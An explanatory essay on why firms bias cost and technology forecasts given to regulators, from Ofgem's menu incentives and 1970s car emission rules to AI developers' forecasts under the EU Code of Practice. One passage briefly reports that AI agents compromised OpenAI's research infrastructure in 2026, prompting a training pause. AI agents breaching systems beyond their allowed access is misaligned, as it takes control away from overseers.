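Jensen wanted companies to separate budgets from pay, but a regulator can't easily do the same with a monopoly. Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, decides in advance how much the regional gas and electricity networks may collect from customers over several years. It relies partly on each company's forecast of its own costs. A company that spends less than its allowance keeps part of the difference, so it has a reason to overestimate its costs.

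Ofgem tried to remove this motive with the Information Quality Incentive (IQI), a menu of contracts like those described earlier. It first used the menu for investment in electricity distribution, then extended it to running costs and to other networks. The best evidence comes from the eight-year price controls known as RIIO-1, which began in 2013 for gas networks and electricity transmission and in 2015 for electricity distribution.

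### How the menu worked

Ofgem made its own estimate of what an efficient company would spend, called the baseline. The ratio of the company's forecast to this baseline then determined three things, as the Competition and Markets Authority's *British Gas Trading Limited v The Gas and Electricity Markets Authority* (2015) explains in a ruling on an appeal against Ofgem. One was the company's allowance, which gave Ofgem's estimate a weight of 75% and the company's forecast a weight of 25%. Another was the incentive rate, the share of any underspend that the company kept and of any overspend that it had to bear. The third was an upfront reward or penalty. The company's final gain or loss was

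upfront payment + incentive rate × (allowance − actual spending).

Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) gives the full matrix for RIIO-T1, the price control for transmission networks. Suppose the baseline is 100 and a company knows it will spend 110.

| Forecast | Incentive rate | Allowance | Upfront payment | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 100 | +2.50 | −2.50 |
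| 110 | 47.5% | 102.5 | +1.19 | −2.38 |
| 120 | 45% | 105 | −0.25 | −2.50 |
| 130 | 42.5% | 107.5 | −1.81 | −2.88 |
| 140 | 40% | 110 | −3.50 | −3.50 |

The company loses money whatever it forecasts, because its costs are above the baseline, but it loses least by telling the truth. A forecast of 120 brings a larger allowance and a smaller share of the overspend, but the worse upfront payment slightly outweighs both. The company also gains by cutting costs after forecasting. If it forecasts 110 and spends only 100, it gains 2.38 instead of losing 2.38.

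However, the reward for honesty is tiny. If the baseline is £1 billion, a company that exaggerates its costs by £100 million loses only £1.25 million. The loss grows with the square of the error, as under Brier's rule, so a company that exaggerates by £200 million loses £5 million.

The calculation also assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the baseline. In this example, each extra £1 million on the baseline is worth about £500,000 to the company. If its exaggerated forecast of £1.2 billion persuades Ofgem to raise the baseline by £2.5 million (0.25%), the company breaks even. If the baseline rises by £10 million, the company ends up about £3.8 million better off than if it had been honest.

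Ofgem could have made the penalties larger. In the matrix for electricity distribution, the loss from a given exaggeration was twice as large, and in 2018 Ofgem considered an "enhanced" version in which it would be four times as large. But even then, exaggerating by £100 million would cost the company only £5 million, which a rise of about 1% in the baseline would offset.

### What the companies forecast

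In 2018, Ofgem compared the forecasts companies had submitted for RIIO-1 with what they then expected to spend. It had "fast-tracked" a few companies with good plans, settling their terms early and with less scrutiny.

| Sector | All companies | Fast-tracked | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas distribution | 22% too high | none | 22% |
| Electricity transmission | 20% too high | 14% | 23% |
| Electricity distribution | 10% too high | 1% | 14% |
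| Gas transmission | 3% too high | none | 3% |

Ofgem cautioned that part of the gap could reflect real savings, which the scheme was also meant to encourage. Some of it was luck, because Ofgem had given companies a fixed allowance for wages and materials to rise faster than general inflation, and these prices then rose less than expected. If all the companies had made the same honest mistake about prices, their forecasts would all have been too high.

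The figures were also provisional, because they used data only up to 2016/17, halfway through the price controls for gas and transmission and two years into the one for electricity distribution. The companies forecast the rest of the expected spending. If they were still exaggerating, the true gap was even larger.

The fast-tracked electricity distributors had a low figure even though the menu did not apply to them. They all belonged to one group, Western Power Distribution, which received an upfront reward of £173 million for its plan. In a March 2018 consultation, Ofgem reported an estimate by the consultancy CEPA that fast-tracking was worth £510 million to the group in total. A prize that large may have encouraged a more honest plan. But Ofgem chose the group because its plan looked good, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the prize.

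### Why companies gave up the reward

Ofgem conceded that it could not know what companies would have forecast without the menu. But it estimated that the electricity distributors that were not fast-tracked could have earned about £100 million more by forecasting what they actually spent. That is a quarter of what they expected to earn from the menu and from underspending.

The £100 million may overstate what the companies lost by exaggerating their forecasts, because the calculation assumes those forecasts did not affect Ofgem's baseline. The baseline for these companies was about £17 billion. If their high forecasts had raised it by about 1%, they would have lost nothing.

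Ofgem concluded that the scheme would work only if its own cost baseline was independent of the company's plan and companies cared only about maximising profit. Neither condition held. The plans influenced the baseline, and Ofgem suspected that cautious managers, or managers rewarded for beating a target, would want a generous forecast even if it reduced expected profit. Similarly, budgeting experiments found that truth-inducing pay reduces slack less among cautious people.

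Nearly all the network companies wanted to keep the IQI in some form, according to Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Framework* (2018). They argued that Ofgem had ignored specific reasons why costs had turned out lower. Some also said the menu would have worked better if they had seen it earlier. In electricity distribution, Ofgem set the matrix only after receiving the final plans, so companies had to choose from the menu without knowing the exact terms. Ofgem did not think publishing the matrix earlier would have solved the main problem.

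Ofgem did announce some of the terms for electricity distributors in advance, but then changed them. In 2013 it said that a company whose forecast and spending both matched the baseline would earn its normal return and no bonus. It refused to be more generous because that would raise every company's reward without changing incentives. After the companies submitted their plans, Ofgem cut its baselines further and found that nobody would earn a reward. It therefore moved the break-even point from 100 to 102.9, which reduced the companies' combined net penalty from about £290 million to £3 million.

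British Gas, an energy supplier that pays network charges, appealed. It argued that the change could not improve plans that companies had already submitted, and would lead them to expect similar leniency next time. Ofgem replied that companies would stop making good forecasts if it changed the rules afterwards so that nobody could earn a reward. The Competition and Markets Authority accepted that some adjustment was reasonable but found that Ofgem had gone too far. On Ofgem's own reasoning, four of the 14 distributors should have received an upfront reward rather than a penalty, but Ofgem had set the threshold so that six did. The authority moved the threshold, which raised the net penalty to £81 million.

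Soviet officials had also adjusted bonus formulas once they saw who would lose. Ofgem had a better reason than most for doing so, since its own late changes to the baseline had removed the rewards. But a company deciding how much to exaggerate its forecast would have learned that the announced penalties were negotiable.

### One forecast, made first

Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, used a similar menu in its 2014 price review. Anglian Water's *Future use of menus as part of price setting methodology* (2015) argues that a menu can make companies tell the truth only if they submit a single forecast, before the regulator reveals its own estimate. Ofwat instead let companies make their final choice after it had published its final decisions, which was too late for an honest choice to help it set the baseline.

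Companies mostly ignored the final choice, keeping the position implied by their existing plans in 20 of 26 cases. They had little to gain by changing it. A company that chose 100 and then spent 90 would earn 5.00% of the baseline, compared with 5.10% if it had chosen 90 from the start. When Anglian asked the industry's regulation managers to rate the importance of the choice on a scale of 1 to 5, 11 of the 12 who replied answered 1 or 2.

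The same managers cared much more about how Ofwat would grade their business plans. Ten of the 12 rated that incentive 4 or 5, although Ofwat had not announced the size of the reward. Anglian attributes this largely to reputation, and reports that one industry employee said their chief executive would want to win any contest. Anglian was a regulated company arguing for an end to menus, but the companies' recorded choices support its claim that this menu had little effect.

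A single early submission prevents a company from bidding high to influence the baseline and then choosing honestly from the menu. But the company still gains by exaggerating if the regulator uses that submission to set the company's own baseline. If the regulator ignores the submission, it learns nothing that could improve the baseline. Using each company's forecast to judge the others partly solves this problem, but it works poorly in sectors with few owners. Britain has only one gas transmission company, and in 2018 a single group owned nearly half of the gas distribution sector by asset value.

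### Paying for evidence instead

Ofgem dropped the IQI for gas networks and electricity transmission in its *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (May 2019). Ofgem described the IQI menu as complex and often misunderstood, but its main objection was that it could not estimate costs independently of the companies. *RIIO-ED2 framework decision*, by the economics consultancy Oxera, describes a proposal to replace the IQI in the same way for electricity distribution.

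Under the new system, the incentive rate depended on how well Ofgem could check a company's costs. Ofgem provisionally used 50% for costs it could estimate with confidence from independent evidence, such as past spending or competitive tenders, and 15% for the rest. A company with 60% of its costs in the first group would therefore keep 36% of any underspend. Companies could raise their rate by supplying independent evidence, but not simply by forecasting lower costs. Two companies objected that the system gave the weakest incentives in uncertain areas, where good management might save the most.

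Ofgem also introduced a Business Plan Incentive. It rewarded companies for forecasting below an independent benchmark, and fined companies 10% of any poorly justified cost that Ofgem removed from the less certain part of their plans. Suppose the company with the 36% rate adds £10 million of unnecessary work to that part. It is fined £1 million if Ofgem removes the work, but keeps about £3.6 million if Ofgem misses it. Padding the plan is therefore profitable on average unless Ofgem catches it nearly four times out of five.

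Ofgem kept a version of this incentive for the next round, RIIO-3, and its *RIIO-3 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* (2024) covers it in a chapter called "Truth Telling and Efficiency Incentives". Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations Overview Document* (2025) lists results for eight companies, ranging from a penalty of £16.8 million over five years for the gas distributor SGN to a reward of £26.1 million for Cadent, another gas distributor. Ofgem approved £28.7 billion of upfront spending at the same time.

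These results can depend heavily on the regulator's own calculations. In the draft decision, for example, Northern Gas Networks scored 37.3 on the comparison of its costs with those of similar companies, close to the maximum of 40 for the whole cost assessment. In the final decision it scored −0.4, after Ofgem received updated cost information and found an error in its model. A company that expects swings of this size has less reason to cut its forecast by a few million pounds in the hope of a reward.

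The gap between what companies request and what the regulator allows is also a poor measure of exaggeration. According to Oxera's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations*, Ofgem allowed 74% of the requested baseline spending in its draft decisions and 85% in its final ones five months later. The share rose mostly because Ofgem had changed its own approach, not because the companies had become more honest.

Ofgem is adding an outside check on companies' demand assumptions for ED3, the electricity distribution price control that starts in 2028. Oxera's *Ofgem's RIIO-ED3 SSMD* (2026) reports that all distributors must base their plans on common regional projections of electricity demand, which the National Energy System Operator published in January 2026. From December 2026, the operator will check how each company has applied them. Previous electricity distribution price controls had no such check. The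 check should make it harder for a company to justify extra spending by assuming unusually high demand, but it will not show whether the company has exaggerated the cost of meeting that demand.

Ofgem is also removing the penalty from the cost part of the Business Plan Incentive for ED3, so that part can reward companies for low forecasts but won't penalise them for high ones. Ofgem had already decided in 2018 that auditors could help to verify past spending but would be "far less effective" at holding managers to account for the quality of their forecasts.

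### Car makers and the 1975 standards

Network companies mostly forecast the cost of familiar work, such as replacing pipes and transformers, and the regulator later sees what they spent. A firm's forecast of its own technical progress is harder to check. There may be no past results to compare it with, and the firm can make a pessimistic forecast come true by doing less research.

American car makers gave regulators such forecasts in the 1960s. A California rule required exhaust controls on new cars about a year after the state approved at least two suitable devices. The car makers said they could not have their own ready before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved four devices made by independent suppliers, so the rule would apply to 1966 models. The car makers then announced that they could equip their 1966 models with their own systems. Their original forecast of 1967 may have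 been an honest estimate of a normal development schedule, but it was not the earliest date they could achieve.

The Clean Air Act of 1970 set a much harder task by requiring cars from the 1975 model year to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel than 1970 models. A company could ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a one-year delay if it had made good-faith efforts and could show that the technology was not available. In 1972 the three largest American car makers, Volvo and the truck maker International Harvester asked for the delay. General Motors warned that fitting catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust, to all its 1975 models could halt its production completely. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, refused the requests that May.

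The companies went to court. In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a federal appeals court in Washington had to compare their forecast with the EPA's. The companies relied on their test results, in which no car had met the limits after the required 50,000 miles. The EPA adjusted those results, using assumptions about factors such as lead in petrol and catalyst wear, and predicted that the companies could comply.

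The court held that the companies had to prove the technology was unavailable, but that once they had presented their test results, the EPA had to show that its own prediction was reliable. The court found that the EPA had not done so. The judges also compared the harm from each possible mistake. Wrongly refusing a delay might close factories and put people out of work, while wrongly granting one would make cars somewhat dirtier for a year. The court sent the case back to the EPA, and in April 1973 Ruckelshaus granted the delay.

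This reasoning is sensible for a single decision, but it favours parties that report pessimistic forecasts. The companies had produced most of the test data, and they had no reason to hurry tests that might prove them wrong. Predicting more severe consequences also strengthened their case for delay.

The court also worried that a company could end up worse off for meeting the limits on time. If the EPA refused a delay but gave in later when a large company failed to comply, the company that had complied might have cars that cost more or drove less well than those of the rival that had waited.

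### What was on sale by 1975

Ruckelshaus replaced the original limits for 1975 with weaker ones. Nationally, cars could emit 15 grams of carbon monoxide a mile instead of 3.4, and 1.5 grams of unburned fuel instead of 0.41. California's limits were between the original limits and the new national ones. About 85% of new American cars for 1975 had catalytic converters, including nearly all of General Motors' models, and production did not stop.

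That outcome contradicts the most pessimistic warnings about catalytic converters. It doesn't show that the companies could have met the original limits in 1975, because they no longer had to try. A regulator that acts on a pessimistic forecast loses the chance to test it, like the hospital that withholds a treatment after a false warning. After further delays, the original limit for unburned fuel took effect with the 1980 models, and the carbon monoxide limit began to apply a year later.

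The best evidence that the original limits were achievable came from a competitor, Honda. Its CVCC engine burned fuel more cleanly and needed no catalytic converter. Prototypes met the original 1975 limits in EPA tests in late 1972, and Honda sold a Civic with this engine in the United States as a 1975 model. This showed that "the technology does not exist" was too strong a claim, but it did not prove that Detroit could convert its whole range in time, because the Civic was much smaller than most American cars.

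### Why a firm might hide an invention

In *Strategic Responses to Automobile Emissions Control* (1988), the economist Dennis Yao models a regulator that sets standards more than once and doesn't know how easily the industry can innovate. If early success would lead to a stricter standard later, the industry has a reason to do less research at first, so that progress looks difficult. This is a ratchet effect in which innovation, rather than extra output, leads to the tougher target.

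Steven Puller's *The Strategic Use of Innovation to Influence Regulatory Standards* (2006) considers firms that compete with one another. They too may withhold an invention to avoid a stricter standard, but a firm may also reveal one to raise its rivals' costs. Suppose a new device would add $50 to the cost of every car, and a standard requiring it would raise car prices by $40. Each firm would lose $10 a car, so none would want the regulator to know about the device. But if one firm could make the device for $50 while its rivals had to spend $150, and the standard would raise prices by $100, that firm would gain $50 a car by revealing the device.

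An agreement among the firms would remove this source of information. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the main American car makers and their trade association of conspiring to delay pollution controls, partly by agreeing not to compete in developing them. They settled without admitting to this. Honda was not a party to the case, and it had much to gain from showing that it could meet a standard its larger rivals called impossible.

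Yao's and Puller's models explain why firms might hold back, but they don't measure how often firms do. California's zero-emission mandate shows why it is hard to connect the motive with the behavior. In January 1990, General Motors unveiled an electric prototype, the Impact, and later said it would put the car into production. In September, encouraged partly by the prototype, the state's Air Resources Board required that 2% of the cars the largest makers offered for sale in California in 1998 have no exhaust emissions, rising to 10% in 2003. Any firm deciding whether to show its next prototype could see that doing so might lead to stricter rules.

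The car makers objected that batteries would not be ready by 1998. They had an obvious reason to say so, but this time independent evidence supported them. The board appointed a panel of outside experts, who visited battery developers as well as car makers and concluded in 1995 that advanced batteries were unlikely to be in commercial production before about 2000. In 1996 the board dropped the requirements for 1998 to 2002 but kept the 10% target for 2003, which it later weakened. In return for the 1996 change, the car makers agreed to put a limited number of electric cars with advanced batteries on the road, which gave the board some results to judge by.

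## Case record: what AI developers have forecast, in public and to regulators

The car makers of the 1970s had good reason to tell regulators that progress would be slow. AI developers have mixed incentives because they speak to several audiences. Predicting that a powerful model will arrive soon can attract investors and recruits, but it may also lead a regulator to demand safeguards earlier. Since 2025, developers that signed the European Union's Code of Practice have had to give forecasts to a regulator in addition to those they make in public.

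### Eight public forecasts

Leaders of three American developers made the forecasts below. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, and Elon Musk runs xAI, which makes the Grok models.

| Made | Forecast | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic: "powerful AI" will emerge | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Open |
| March 2025 | Amodei: AI will write 90% of code | September 2025 | True at Anthropic, by Amodei's account, but not across the industry |
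| March 2025 | Amodei: AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Depends on whose code counts |
| June 2025 | OpenAI: its coming models will reach "High" capability in biology | No date | OpenAI applied this tier in July 2025 |
| August 2025 | Musk: Grok 5 will be out | End of 2025 | Missed |
| October 2025 | OpenAI: an automated research intern | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's definition and measurements |
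| October 2025 | OpenAI: an automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Open |
| November 2026 | Musk: Grok 5 will pass Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | January or February 2027 | Open |

OpenAI announced its two research goals in a livestream. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* quotes Altman's warning: "We may totally fail at this goal". The Information reported the target dates as a "very specific prediction" by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A company can sensibly set a target that it has only a 30% chance of meeting, but anyone who reads that target as a forecast will expect the system too soon. Investors had a particular reason to listen, since OpenAI was also planning $1.4 trillion of computing.

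On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the first goal on time. It defined a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of its research staff. But over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

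That fits the phrase "under human direction", but the definition sets no minimum success rate, so a system could qualify whether it finished 40% of such tasks or 90%. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had met the goal "according to its own metrics".

OpenAI controlled nearly everything that decided the outcome, including the research, the definition and the measurements. It could also change the pace of the research. On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The intern goal survived that pause, but a longer one might make OpenAI miss the 2028 goal. OpenAI promises to slow or stop development of systems it can't sufficiently safeguard. If March 2028 passes without an automated researcher, outsiders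 may not be able to tell whether OpenAI misjudged the difficulty or chose to slow down.

Anthropic made its forecast to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting proposals for a national AI plan. It defined "powerful AI" as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on their own for hours, days or weeks. In the same submission, it asked for tighter controls on chip exports and 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, and forecasting that powerful AI would arrive early strengthened the case for both.

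Anthropic's forecast covers the whole field, so a rival could make it come true. There is already strong evidence for it in mathematics. In November 2026 Anthropic released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proof on his blog that month. But "most disciplines" covers far more than mathematics, and Anthropic did not say how to test the claim.

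Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and that it might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. In October 2025 he said that the first forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. AI's share of code was still far lower across the software industry.

Anthropic could influence the share of code written by AI at its own offices much more than the share elsewhere, by improving its models and by telling its engineers to use them. That share also depends on what counts as code. If an AI model writes 900 lines of throwaway test scripts while engineers write the 100 lines of the finished product, the AI share is 90% when the scripts are counted and zero when only the product is.

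International Business Times UK reported Musk's latest forecast, made on 10 November 2026. He called xAI's unreleased Grok 4.8 "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5 and predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months. Because he named a specific model, the forecast is easier to check than a promise to have the best model in the world, though people may still disagree about which tests to use. xAI controls when it releases Grok 5, but it still missed the 2025 date. A forecast like this can also help xAI before anyone can check it, because it might persuade a customer to put off a long contract with Anthropic. xAI would benefit from that delay even if Grok 5 came late.

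OpenAI's biology forecast is the closest of the eight to what a regulator wants. "High" is a tier in OpenAI's safety framework for models that could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. A month after the forecast, OpenAI treated its new ChatGPT agent as having reached that tier. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes this as a precautionary decision that the model *may* have reached the threshold. The developers of Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think made similar decisions.

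OpenAI's forecast therefore came true through its own judgement under uncertainty. A less cautious developer with the same test results might have decided its model was still below the tier, and its forecast would then have looked premature.

### Why these cases cannot establish a bias

Five of the eight forecasts have reached their deadlines or come true. A strict reader, who takes Amodei to have meant all code everywhere and ignores his "may", would count three of the five as too early, while a generous reader would count only Musk's.

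Even the strict count would be weak evidence that developers are too optimistic. If each forecast date were equally likely to prove too early or too late, and the errors were independent, at least three of the five forecasts would prove too early half the time. The errors are not independent, because all five forecasts depended on how fast AI improved over roughly the same eighteen months, and Amodei made two of them, both about the same trend.

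The eight are not a random sample either. Reporters repeat bold dates, critics remember the ones that fail, and few outsiders see the duller forecasts executives give their boards. To measure a bias, a researcher would need every forecast a group of companies made over some period, with the test for each one settled before the result was known. The researcher would also need to know how confident each speaker was, because "by September" could mean a date the speaker has a 50% chance of meeting in their own view, or one they are 90% sure of meeting.

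A measured bias in these forecasts would not prove dishonesty. People who lead AI companies may be more optimistic about AI than most people, and may sincerely believe predicted dates that turn out wrong.

### The EU's duty to forecast

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool that helps developers show they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. The Commission's list of signatories does not include Meta or two of the main Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

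*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the forecasting duty in Measure 1.1 of its safety chapter. Each developer that signs must write a safety framework that divides risks into *systemic risk tiers*, which are levels of model capability or risk that the developer defines. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. For each risk with tiers, the developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached.

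Suppose a developer has defined three tiers for cyberattacks and its best model is in the second. It must forecast when it will have a model in the third, and explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and on forecasts made jointly with other developers. A developer must define tiers for four risks, so it must make at least four forecasts. The risks are cyberattacks, mass-casualty weapons such as biological ones, loss of human control over AI, and harmful manipulation.

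The forecast comes true when the developer *has* such a model, released or not. This suits a regulator worried about theft or about dangerous use inside the company, but it also means the developer may be the only one who can see the event happen.

Signatories must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, unredacted access to the framework within five business days of confirming it. They must reassess the framework at least once a year after putting a model on the market, and explain any changes. They must also use their best efforts to collect evidence for the forecasts by monitoring how people use their models.

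Before putting a model on the market, a developer must separately describe how it intends to develop the model further over the next six months, how later models may differ in capabilities, and what new safeguards it intends to add. These plans help the AI Office interpret a forecast, since an honest forecast depends on what the developer intends to do. For example, a forecast of no new cyber tier for two years would need explaining if the developer also planned to train heavily on hacking tasks.

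### What a developer gains from a late date

Measure 1.1 does not reward accurate forecasts or penalise wrong ones. In the Code's preamble, Samwald and colleagues write that the AI Office will treat information about future developments as "subject to change". This protects developers that forecast in good faith, but it also lets developers submit forecasts that suit them at little risk.

Other parts of the Code give developers a reason to avoid forecasting an early date. A developer must describe the safeguards each tier would require. If it can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon be unacceptable, it must act before continuing. Suppose a developer expects to reach the next tier in six months, but the security that tier requires will take nine months to build. By forecasting twelve months instead of six, the developer would hide from the AI Office that the security will be three months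 late.

If the developer's model does reach the tier after six months, the developer has to stop and wait for the security work, while a rival that prepared on time can continue. This gives developers a reason to make good forecasts for their own use, but not necessarily to share them.

Events at OpenAI in August 2026 suggest what a developer can lose when a model reaches a tier. On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have "critical" cyber capabilities under its own safety framework, and moved the model to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power it allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. But its allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the loss. By these figures, total computing power for reinforcement learning fell by only about 2%.

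The restriction therefore slowed one line of research much more than it slowed the company. If that is typical, developers have less to lose by admitting that a model has reached a tier than one would infer from the headline figure. The case also shows that a developer can quickly move effort between models, which gives it some control over which one reaches a tier and when. OpenAI published the date of its finding, but not when it had expected Astra to reach this level.

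The AI Act offers some protection against deliberate deception, because the Commission can fine a developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. To fine a developer over a forecast, the Commission would probably need internal documents showing that the developer expected something else. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission's enforcement began only on 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

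### What the published frameworks contain

METR drafted an example Measure 1.1 forecast. The developer fills in the probability of exceeding its current cyber tier within a given number of months, then gives the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of its estimate, along with its reasons and assumptions. METR left the numbers blank because the developer in the example is hypothetical.

Real developers have published much less. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels" for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and AI research, and recommends a level of security for each, but does not attach dates to the levels. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) follows the Code closely in places and states that xAI reviews the risk tiers for each category of risk. Its sections on analysing and accepting risks contain no dates either. It also repeats much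 of what the Code requires for monitoring after release, but leaves out the part about collecting evidence for timelines.

This does not show that either company broke the Code. The Code requires signatories to publish only a summary of their framework, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce risk. They can remove sensitive commercial information, such as a date for the next big jump in capability. The AI Office may hold detailed forecasts that nobody else has seen, but the public can't yet use them to judge any developer's accuracy. The oldest would be less than a year and a half old, since the Code dates from July 2025.

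Google uses a kind of short-range forecast when it sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If the critical level corresponded to a score of 80 on some test, and models usually gained 10 points between assessments, an alert at 70 would give just enough warning. Google may move the alert if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level, or if progress speeds up. An outsider would need to see the old and new thresholds and the scores to know whether such a change was justified.

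Many tiers are too vague to score forecasts about them. One of Google's tiers for AI research applies when a model has been used to accelerate AI development and, as a result, progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Two honest experts could disagree by a year about when that happened. Another tier applies when a model can fully automate the work of any team at Google working to improve AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. That is much easier to check, at least for someone inside Google.

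*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that every developer scored below 25% for how well it defined the risks it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The study also found that without records of what changed and why, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weakened commitment. A developer that redefines a tier shortly before reaching it can make its earlier forecast impossible to score.

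METR's example cyber tier is more exact. A model reaches it by solving, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. But the result still depends on how much effort the developer puts into testing. A model might solve 45% of the challenges in a quick test and 55% after a month of work on its tools and instructions. The Code requires thorough testing before release to prevent such underestimates, but it allows lighter tests during development. A developer could therefore learn late, by accident or by choice, that its model had already reached the tier.

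OpenAI's public goals overlap with these tiers. METR's example tier for AI research applies to a model that either completes, with 50% reliability, machine learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or more than doubles researchers' speed. OpenAI says its research intern handles some tasks that would take days, but gives no reliability figure. An automated researcher would be close to Google's level for automating a whole team. The March 2028 goal is therefore close to a public forecast of when OpenAI will reach a high-risk tier, and the audience for that goal mostly welcomes an early date.

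### The Signatory Taskforce

The AI Office chairs a Taskforce where signatories discuss how to apply the Code. In March 2026 they discussed having developers supply anonymised forecasts twice a year. Anonymity might make developers more candid, since a company would have less reason to fear that forecasting an early date would bring it extra scrutiny. Two rounds a year would also build a record faster than an annual review of each framework.

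Anonymity makes the forecasts less useful for overseeing individual developers, though. Suppose five developers expect to reach a dangerous tier in 4, 6, 8, 20 and 24 months. The median of 8 months is useful for planning across the industry, but the AI Office would not know which developer was four months away and needed attention first. It also could not compare any company's forecasts with its later results. If developers then based their own Measure 1.1 forecasts on the group's median, as the Code permits, the company four months away could report eight months and cite the median as its source.

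The AI Office does not appear to have settled the matter at the next reported meeting, on 17 July 2026. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* summarises that meeting without mentioning forecasts. It covers monitoring after release, copyright, and clauses that let a developer consider going further because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe system. The AI Office said developers should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances.

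These clauses complicate forecasting because if a developer would push ahead only after a rival did, its honest forecast depends on what it expects the rival to do. Two developers could each plan to wait for the other and both forecast a late date in good faith, but one unexpected release would then make both forecasts wrong.

### US law asks about risks, not dates

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, as Anthropic explains in introducing its own. The framework must cover the thresholds a developer uses to decide whether a model could pose such a risk. Developers must also regularly send the state a summary of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law does not require developers to say when they expect to cross a threshold.

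SB 53 could still affect forecasts that developers volunteer. It forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that published a reassuringly late date while its own staff expected a much earlier one might violate this rule. Developers can avoid that risk by never giving a date, so the rule may discourage honest forecasts as well as false ones.

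New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that the act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. These duties cover present safeguards and past events. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments from September 2026, has so far led to similar measures. According to Reuters, six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

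Congress was considering three major proposals in early December 2026. Transformer reported that month that all three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Officials could do both by testing existing models. One proposal, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. To use that power sensibly, officials would need a forecast of how fast capabilities would grow without a limit. Otherwise they could not tell whether the limit would slow anything down. Developers would again be the best informed about this, and would also have the most to lose from the forecast.

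OpenAI argues that the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. These measurements would help outsiders make their own forecasts and check the companies' forecasts. But a company could publish them faithfully without disclosing what it expects.

### How securities law protects forecasts to investors

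Investors in the United States can sue a company that misleads them, but the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives forecasts special protection. The act covers "forward-looking statements", including a company's plans for its products. Investors lose their case if the company labelled the statement as forward-looking and added meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if they can't prove that the speaker knew the statement was false.

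Either defence is enough. A federal appeals court in New York confirmed in *Slayton v. American Express* (2010) that the law protects a forecast with meaningful warnings, whatever the speaker knew. Suppose the head of a listed AI company publicly forecasts an automated researcher by March 2028 but privately expects it in 2031. The company may escape liability to investors if it warns specifically that chip shortages or failed training runs could delay the system.

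The protection has limits. A general remark that the future is uncertain does not count as a meaningful warning, and courts reject warnings that present a problem as possible when it has already happened. A company could not rely on a warning that training runs might fail if its main run had failed the week before. The act also applies only to private lawsuits, so the Securities and Exchange Commission can still bring its own case.

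The act covers a company only if it already files public reports with the commission, and it does not protect statements made in connection with an initial public offering. OpenAI was privately owned when Altman announced its research goals, so it could not have relied on the act. Courts have an older doctrine that can protect private companies' forecasts, but it also requires specific warnings. Altman candidly warned that the company might "totally fail", but he named no particular obstacle.

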